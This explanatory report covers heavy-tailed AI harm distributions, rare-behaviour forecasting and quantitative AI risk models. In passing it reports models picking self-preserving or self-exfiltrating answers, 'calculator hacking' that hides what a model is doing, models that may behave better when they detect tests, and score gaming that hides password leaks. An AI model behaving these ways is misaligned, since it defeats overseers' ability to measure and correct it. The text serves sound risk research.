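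Moderate uncertainty about each factor is enough to make the tail heavy. Suppose four independent factors are each lognormal and each falls within a factor of 2.7 of its median about two-thirds of the time. The natural logarithm of their product then has a standard deviation of 2, and the product's mean is 7.4 times its median. This is the wide lognormal from the opening comparison, where it gave $100 million losses a higher probability than the power law did. If the factors rise and fall together, perhaps because subtle faults both reach more users and escape notice for longer, the tail is even heavier. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, the mean is about 150 times the median.

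However, multiplication alone gives a finite mean, and real factors have limits. For example, a fault cannot affect more than 100% of users. This mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect losses far above the median, but not an infinite mean.

### Attackers who choose their targets

Accidents happen more or less at random, but an attacker can choose the target where an attack would do the most damage. If potential losses across many targets are exponentially distributed, the loss at the worst target would be only several times the average, but it would be far larger if they follow a power law. Choosing the worst target therefore greatly increases harm when potential losses already vary enormously, but it can't create a heavy tail by itself.

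Most criminals want money, and the most profitable crimes aren't always the most damaging. AI may matter more for the few who want to cause as much damage as possible. Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person with AI could do what once took teams of experts and large resources. That would lead to more attempts at the most destructive attacks, which have so far been rare because few people have the skills.

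Recent evidence mostly concerns more ordinary attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Cheaper and faster attacks on poorly defended organisations make losses more frequent, but they provide little evidence about the size of the largest losses.

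### Harm near a critical point

Thresholds can also make harm extreme. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a heavy tail from a threshold. The model has a randomly varying parameter, α, which might represent computing power or the intensity of an attack. Harm is zero while α is below a critical value, α_c. Above α_c, the system moves to a new state, which affects how much harm occurs. Perrier concludes that the chance of very large harm is effectively the chance of crossing α_c, and that harm has a tail like a power law.

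A sound version of this result needs two assumptions. One is that harm just past the critical point grows like an inverse power of the distance past it:

harm = K / (α − α_c)^q

where K and q are positive constants. Harm exceeds y only if α lies above α_c by less than (K/y)^(1/q). The other assumption is that α has a positive, continuous probability density f at α_c. The chance of landing in a very narrow interval there is then close to the density times the width of the interval, so for large y

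P(harm > y) ≈ f(α_c) × (K/y)^(1/q)

This is a power law with a = 1/q. When q = 1, ten times the harm requires landing ten times closer to the critical point, which is ten times less likely. The mean is infinite whenever q is 1 or more, even if α itself has a thin tail or a fixed upper limit.

Perrier's proof also assumes that the system's response becomes infinite at α_c, but it reverses an inequality. It equates large harm with α being more than a small distance past α_c, when harm is actually largest just past α_c. As y grows, the჻chance of harm above y would then approach the full chance of crossing α_c, when it should shrink to zero. The chance of crossing is still a valid upper bound on the chance of large harm, so keeping α well below α_c would still work as a safeguard in this model. However, the bound could greatly overstate how often catastrophes happen.

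In the paper's own example, by contrast, harm grows gradually. The example uses a "fold", a standard model of sudden change, with the formula x³ − αx. The stable state is x = √(α/3) and the critical value of α is zero, so the state starts at zero and grows as α rises. Perrier suggests |x| or x² as measures of loss, which makes harm proportional to √α or α respectively. Extreme harm therefore requires an extreme α. Harm has a thin tail if α follows an exponential distribution, an upper limit if α has one, and a heavy tail only if α has one.

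The sound version is also odd in that harm is greatest just past the threshold and falls as α rises further, whereas most worries about AI are that more capability will do more harm. Cascades fit the mathematics better. Their average size is 1/(1 − R), which is an inverse power (q = 1) of the distance to the critical point, though here R approaches that point from below. If R varies from day to day and is sometimes very close to 1, average cascade sizes follow a power law with a = 1 until the number of systems limits them.

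Many thresholds involve nothing infinite. As in the ten-stage task described earlier, an obstacle disappears and harm jumps from zero to some limited amount.

### A sudden success in a hacking test

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an unusually clear example of a sudden jump in test results. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while the two later models did so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but that would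 still be a large increase from zero.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden abilities like this are real or are artefacts of the metric. Sceptics point out that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a jump. For example, if a model must complete all 32 steps of an attack, and its success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing the attack rises from 3% to 72%, assuming the steps are independent.

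Results that AISI published in April 2026 from an easier 32-step simulation fit this account. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, 38% more, and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first full successes.

Progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also looks less abrupt on other tests. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success rose from 17% to 39% on its hard challenges and from 27% to 59% on its simulated attack scenarios. Neither model solved any of its most difficult challenges. The gains are large, so the result on Zero Energy isn't purely an artefact of scoring. They also mean that the newer model was much more capable, whereas a step change in the strict sense follows a small increase in capability.

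If a thief gains nothing until the last stage of an attack succeeds, the all-or-nothing score is closer to the harm, and a jump in that score means a real jump in harm to the victim. Partial scores are more useful for predicting the jump, though experts can still misjudge its timing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Once a model passes every time, its all-or-nothing score can't show further improvement, but a fall in cost can. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A cost reduction of about 60% could matter a great deal to an attacker with thousands of possible targets.

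### From a jump in a test to a jump in harm

The test removed several obstacles that real attackers face. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker would also need access to the model, a motive, and a way to profit from the break-in.

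Real networks also differ from one another, which tends to smooth out total harm. Suppose each of 10,000 companies has a network that a model can break into only above a certain level of ability. Each company goes suddenly from safe to vulnerable, but if those levels are evenly spread, the number of vulnerable companies rises in a straight line as ability grows. If half the companies use the same software with the same settings, their levels coincide and 5,000 become vulnerable at once. Whether a step in ability becomes a step in harm therefore depends partly on how similar the targets are.

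So far, the evidence shows a clearer jump in ability than in damage. The NCSC titled its response to the AISI results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A month earlier, officials had seen a surge in discoveries of software weaknesses but no matching rise in their exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The agency still expected a sharp increase within months, so the damage may only be delayed.

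### Reasons to expect thinner tails

Many AI systems have little power to cause a large loss. A shopping agent with a $1,000 spending limit can't lose more than that in one go, and a chatbot that can only answer questions can't wire money to a thief. Such limits cap individual losses at a level the owner knows in advance. They protect less well against a fault shared by many systems, since 100,000 agents losing $1,000 each would lose $100 million in total.

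Defenders can also cut a disaster short. Hugging Face had already identified and contained the July 2026 attack when OpenAI contacted the company about it (Fortune, 2026). AI helps defenders repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. In the infection example, halving the time defenders need doubles the tail exponent, which can make an infinite mean finite.

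But attackers get faster too, and the exponent depends on the ratio between the two speeds. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, tails could get heavier even while defences improve.

Safeguards may improve along with capability. OpenAI reports that in tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The real chance may be lower because attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors high-risk users, but we can't tell how much lower from the refusal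 rate alone.

Model diversity offers some protection if models fail for different reasons, but Jo and colleagues leave open whether they do. Differences in how firms use the same model also help. For example, a fault in how a model reads medical scans doesn't affect a company that uses it to write advertisements.

Finally, many AI harms are small and unrelated, such as a wrong opening time or a clumsy translation. Like the unrelated software faults in the earlier example, they add up to a predictable total, and planning as if each error might be a catastrophe would be a mistake.

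Even if a large majority of harms were of this kind, the overall tail would not be thin. Suppose 999 losses in every 1,000 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, and the remaining one follows a power law with the same mean and a = 1.5. About one loss in 5.2 million would exceed $100 million, and practically all of those would come from the power law. A record of 10,000 losses would contain only about ten from the power law, most of them below $1 million.

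## Can small tests predict a model's worst behaviour across billions of uses?

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but its users may send billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in the tests can therefore happen many times a day after release. Researchers have found ways to estimate how often it will happen, but the published checks of those estimates cover far fewer than a billion uses. The estimates also measure how often bad outputs occur, not how much harm they cause.

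### The arithmetic of scale

If each use independently has a probability p of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one in n uses is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

and the expected number is np. Suppose p is 1 in 10 million. A test of 5,000 prompts has only a 0.05% chance of showing the behaviour. A billion uses should produce about 100 cases, and the chance of none at all is practically zero.

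The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful output a day as 1. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

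A test that finds no bad outputs is weak evidence that a model will be safe across billions of uses. By the rule of three, 5,000 prompts without a bad output are still compatible with as many as 600,000 bad outputs in a billion uses. Pass-or-fail scoring also discards information, because it gives the same score to a prompt that nearly always gets a safe answer and one that could easily have got a bad answer.

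### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the "elicitation probability" of each test query, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the scores to have a roughly exponential tail (ξ = 0). If they do, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer queries.

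The line means that each tenfold step in rarity multiplies ln p by the same fraction, which is one half in the invented example below. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest are extrapolated from the line.

| How rare the query is | Chance of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
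| 1 in a million | 32% |

Jones and colleagues use such a line to forecast three quantities. The first is the highest elicitation probability in a deployment of a given size, which is about 10% for 100,000 queries in this example. The second is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. The third is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers every query once.

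The same line gives the expected number of bad outputs. In the example, a billion queries would produce about 5,700, and about 99% of them would come from the riskiest thousandth of queries. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have a 0.6% chance of producing a bad output.

With only ten scores, the slope of the line has a standard error of about a third of its value, even if the tail is exactly exponential. In the example, moving the slope by one standard error either way changes the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query from 10% to about 3% or 23%. The exponential tail is also an assumption. Jones and colleagues support it partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, which is suggestive but not a proof.

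### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each substance, and used these to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They also tested whether models would choose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answer to a multiple-choice question. For this test, they used 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

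They made most forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a value of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
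| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a chosen level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one bad output | 19 | 330 |
| Multiple choice: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Multiple choice: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The line did better on every row, which supports fitting the tail separately from the typical query. But the two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged the model's answers over sets of ten multiple-choice questions. A 47-fold error is also large. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

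The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too high is safer for the public than one that is too low, though it could lead a developer to hold back a model unnecessarily.

Most of the dangerous-information tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because this takes little compute. A model can word the same information in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when using the highest probability seen in the test.

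Deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion uses would have to extend the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they couldn't check because that would take millions or billions of queries.

### When the test misses a kind of prompt

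The method did worse in an independent test on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, a deployment only about eight times the size of the test, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

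Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast's error into parts. Random variation among the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The forecast is too low if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test missed, because the line then describes only the common kinds. The same problem arises when a shared component does not show up in a ten-year loss record.

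This breakdown may explain why the two papers found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, so these were probably more alike than prompts from the public. If so, the WildChat result is the better guide to ordinary use, although it covers only one mild behaviour and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version of the training cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. Such training could improve the score without improving the behaviour, for example if the model learned to reveal the password later in its reply, beyond the part that is scored. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from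 each of several versions of a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained one in none.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small one directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues showed how much a single answer can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

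To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ [h × P(answer | original) / P(answer | altered copy)]

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had taken 500 answers from the original model, they would have had about a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

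The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per query, so they could not be used to check probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. One reported estimate is 5 in a trillion. Estimates that small could be far too low if the original model misbehaves in ways that the altered copy rarely does.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on much rarer events, down to 1 in a billion, for which independent reference probabilities were available. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The team also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows sampling techniques from statistical physics, but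 it found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. These tests used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and events that a computer can verify exactly, such as whether a certain word appears. Judging whether an answer is dangerous is harder. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 100,000 and the true rate is one in a billion, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about 10,000 to 1.

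### The test on 7,725 paraphrases

Angell and colleagues also asked how well estimates for some queries predict the risk of others. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in all. Paraphrasing alone often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one wording is weak evidence of the risk from a request in general.

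They randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries exceed τ, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new queries will too. Forecasts like this closely matched the results of the simulated deployment.

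This was an easier test than predicting real use. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and a random split almost always puts some of them in both sets, so the deployment set contained new wordings but practically no new requests. It was also only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. The researchers did not extend the tail beyond the evaluation results, so if no evaluation query exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new queries.

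Angell and colleagues suggest using their method to measure the elicitation probabilities and the extreme-value line to extrapolate them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which estimates how often random inputs produce a particular next word, makes a similar suggestion. Better measurements would reduce one source of error, but they can't reveal kinds of prompts missing from the test set.

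### When real use differs from the test

All these forecasts depend on test queries resembling the ones users will send. OpenAI tries to ensure this by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and compared these rates with those after release. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

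The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product. Changes in users' prompts caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, which is encouraging for a routine update, but the researchers warn against assuming errors will stay this small when a model gains new abilities or tools.

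Replaying real conversations also avoids the problem that models can recognise artificial tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a perfect extrapolation from test results will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

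But replays only count behaviours that appear in the sample. OpenAI's replays cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

Adversaries violate the assumption more severely than changes in ordinary use do. The forecasts treat queries as random draws, so a one-in-a-million query would appear about once in a million tries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may find it much sooner and can then share it. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million query had a 32% chance of producing a bad output. If people copied it until it made up 1 in 10,000 queries, it would add about 32,000 bad outputs per billion queries to the 5,700 in the forecast.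 Jones and colleagues limited their experiments to adversaries who don't adapt.

New uses can have a similar effect even when nobody intends harm. Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries today asks an AI agent to delete files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones 10% of the time. If a new product raises the share of such queries to 1 in 1,000, mistaken deletions per query rise 100-fold, although the other 99.9% of queries look the same as before. More generally, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their most extreme risks.

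Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continuously with queries from the live system. This would detect gradual changes and might give some warning as the highest elicitation probabilities rise. It would help less with an attack that spreads within hours.

### From bad outputs to harm

A forecast of bad outputs estimates their frequency but not their severity, even when researchers call the outputs "harmful". The requests Angell and colleagues used include one for help posting fake reviews of a rival bar and one for help beating up a neighbour. A sufficiently helpful answer to either counts as one harmful output.

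Getting from outputs to harm takes at least two more quantities:

harmful events above size x = uses × P(bad output) × P(harm, given a bad output) × P(severity > x, given harm)

The third factor depends on whether anyone acts on the output, whether another safeguard stops them, and whether they could have done the same damage without the model. The fourth factor is the severity distribution.

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and produces 5,700 bad outputs, as in the earlier example, and that one in 1,000 of these causes a loss, with an average loss of $1 million. If losses follow the exponential distribution from the opening comparison, one above $100 million would practically never happen. If they follow the power law, it would happen about once every two and a half years. Forecasting the number of bad outputs more accurately would not show which distribution is right.

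Severity may also vary with the request. If the people able to do the most damage send unusual, technical requests, the average loss from common bad outputs will be a poor guide to the loss from rare ones. Developers would need to estimate the third and fourth factors separately for each kind of request. They might trace a sample of conversations flagged for fraud to actual losses, but they would have to rely on expert judgement for biological weapons, where there may be no losses to trace.

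Severity is easy to measure for a few behaviours, such as runaway responses, whose cost in dollars is their length multiplied by the price of generating text. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a response exceeds a given length, for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often such responses happen in real use.

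The formula also leaves out common-cause failures. If one fault made 5,700 agents sell the same shares within a minute, the combined loss could be much larger than the total from 5,700 separate mistakes.

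## What harm distributions do quantitative AI risk models use?

To forecast harm, a risk model needs a severity distribution as well as a forecast of how often an AI model misbehaves. Several research groups have built risk models that combine the two. They have almost no AI loss data to fit, so they rely mostly on expert judgement and on formulas borrowed from insurance and engineering. The choice of formula can determine how much harm rare events contribute, even before anyone estimates a probability.

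### Wide bands instead of a curve

Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power use probabilistic risk assessment to trace chains of events that could end in disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and to estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and write scenarios in which these lead to harm. They then give each scenario a likelihood level and one of six severity levels.

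| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Each death threshold is the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number (21, then 21 × 34, and so on), so each step up the scale is larger than the last. Wisakanto and colleagues chose such a scale because AI harms can cascade from a local incident to a global one. The $40 billion figure is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the other damage thresholds up to level 5 all equal $10 million per death.

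The scheme has no severity curve, so it doesn't assume a thin tail. Its scoring table also doesn't underweight rare catastrophes. A scenario with at least a 1 in 10 chance of killing 20 people gets a risk level of 5 out of 9, and so does one with at least a 1 in a million chance of killing 3.5 million. The expected deaths at those lower limits are 2 and 3.5, so giving both scenarios the same score is roughly consistent with their expected harm.

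Likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten give only a rough estimate of the tail exponent. Suppose assessors put the chance of more than 40,000 deaths one level above the chance of more than 3.5 million. The two probabilities could be almost equal or could differ by a factor of 100, so the tail exponent between those sizes could be anything from 0 to about 1. With a gap of two levels, it could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, which includes both finite and infinite means.

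The assessment also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, not a sum, so that averaging can't hide a serious risk. But ten scenarios at level 5 get the same overall score as one, although together they carry about ten times the expected harm. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this kind of imprecision as "a mediocre answer to the right question", and argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise.

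A three-round Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise, also uses severity levels. The 272 experts spread probability over five levels. Unlike a single rating, their answers give the chance of exceeding each boundary between levels, but they can't show how harm varies within the top level. For example, if experts put 1% on a level that starts at $1 billion and has no upper limit, that level adds at least $10 million to expected harm. If the average loss within it is $100 billion, it adds $1 billion.

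### Expert ranges with a maximum

The research organisation SaferAI estimates losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

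An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. The team first uses past data to set values for a world without useful AI. It then asks how each value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Experts can give any figure at each level of difficulty, so modelled harm doesn't have to rise gradually with capability.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. To cover the whole set of scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. For damage and other quantities, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. The team fits a PERT distribution to the answers. This is a curve with a minimum a, a peak at m, a maximum b and a mean of

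(a + 4m + b) / 6

Values above b are impossible. In extreme value theory terms, ξ always lies between −1 and −0.2, so the tail is thinner than an exponential tail whatever the experts believe. The maximum also has a large effect on the mean. If a is $0.1 million and m is $1 million, raising b from $10 million to $100 million raises the mean from $2.35 million to $17.35 million.

The team infers b from each expert's range and stated confidence, and experts differ in how well they express uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between experts' distance from the average and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

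The curve mainly describes an expert's uncertainty about a single value used to calculate expected yearly damage. Its fixed maximum would be a very strong assumption if it instead described how damage varies from one attack to the next. Attacks could average $2 million in damage even if one occasionally caused $5 billion. SaferAI's cyber models therefore mostly leave out the severity of individual attacks, and they can't show how likely an extremely bad year is.

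The companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), blurs this distinction. It gives two examples of what such models could produce: a probability that annual damage will exceed some amount, and 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. These can differ greatly. If a $100 billion attack is known to happen once a century on average, expected damage is certain to be $1 billion a year, but about 99 years in 100 have no damage.

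Even with bounded inputs, the human experts' estimates of total risk were very skewed. Their mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated totals, which Murray and colleagues take as a sign of a heavier tail. An exponential distribution cannot produce this pattern, because its mean is at the 63rd percentile. A lognormal distribution produces it when the standard deviation of the logarithm exceeds about 1.35. A few very high estimates pull up the average, but the skew isn't evidence about the sizes of real attacks.

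The simulated experts gave a much less skewed result. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The language model therefore differed most from the humans on the quantities that matter most for extreme losses. For eight of the nine scenarios, there are no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the model's.

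The scenarios also favour familiar harm, because the team preferred attacks that have been common in the past. The results are also becoming outdated. In October 2025 the best AI system could solve 55% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks, and AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine modelled scenarios. The team also modelled an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which raised the estimates substantially further. The newest AI systems can break into AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, so that version is probably closer to what attackers could do with today's best systems.

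### Events that nobody has imagined

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry more about disasters that are missing from every list, to which no analyst can assign a probability. They start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time, and each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. Catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate. In "one simplest case", the losses follow an exponential distribution.

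The choice of distribution matters as much here as in the opening comparison of accidents. If catastrophes happen once a decade and cost $10 billion on average, one costing more than $100 billion happens about once every 220,000 years under the exponential, but about once every 1,600 years under a power law with a = 1.5 and the same mean.

The exponential is only a placeholder. The main model is a Lévy process, in which changes over separate periods are independent and depend only on the length of the period. It adds a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations to the catastrophic losses:

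X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

X(t) now measures gains minus losses, α is the trend, and σw(t) is the fluctuation. Carpenter and colleagues say this framework can handle distributions with massive extremes, as Lévy processes in general can.

Their own proofs are more restrictive because they use a moment-generating function, the average value of e^(sZ). In its usual form, this function is finite for some positive s only if the tail of Z falls at least as fast as an exponential. Taken literally, this condition rules out every heavy tail, even the lognormal. The condition is easy to relax for their results about expected loss, which need only a finite mean. But their practical rule for deciding whether to write another scenario also uses the variance, which a heavy tail can make infinite. They also estimate mean severity by averaging observed losses, which is unreliable when tails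 are heavy. A user could therefore replace the exponential with a heavy-tailed distribution and still be using a method that assumes thin tails.

The proposal's more original idea is to split the work between an agency and a separate group of underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks. The agency writes a detailed disaster scenario, and the underwriters estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency then combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

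Each disaster scenario that analysts imagine adds its yearly probability times its average loss to their estimate of expected yearly loss. For example, a scenario that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion adds $500 million a year. Analysts who would have noticed only a fifth of such risks without imagining scenarios would underestimate expected loss by an average of $400 million a year per risk.

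Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write disaster stories from the underwriters who estimate their probability, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who didn't write the story are freer to give it a probability near zero. The paper shows that this separation improves the estimate if underwriters make smaller errors for larger imagined disasters, but it assumes that this condition holds. SaferAI's nine experts disagreed more about quantities such as damage as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which suggests that errors may instead grow.

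The US government's terrorism insurance programme already runs a similar exercise. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The exercise doesn't test the harder half of the proposal, which is estimating probabilities. An attack at exactly that place and time has almost no chance of happening, so to estimate a useful frequency, underwriters would have to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents.

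Adding scenarios widens the range of losses that analysts consider, but the range still has an upper limit. If underwriters attach one loss figure to each scenario, the combined estimate gives no probability to losses above the highest figure. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some disasters will stay unimagined and warn that analysts who have speculated at length may become overconfident about what remains.

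### An ordinary distribution with a small heavy part

A modeller can also put the heavy tail in by hand. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, begins with a "lookalike", the distribution of losses or delays in a comparable process that has better data, such as a conventional warehouse robot. With probability 1 − ε, the AI system's loss follows the lookalike. With a small probability ε, it follows a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto:

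P(loss > x) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss > x) + ε × P(extreme loss > x)

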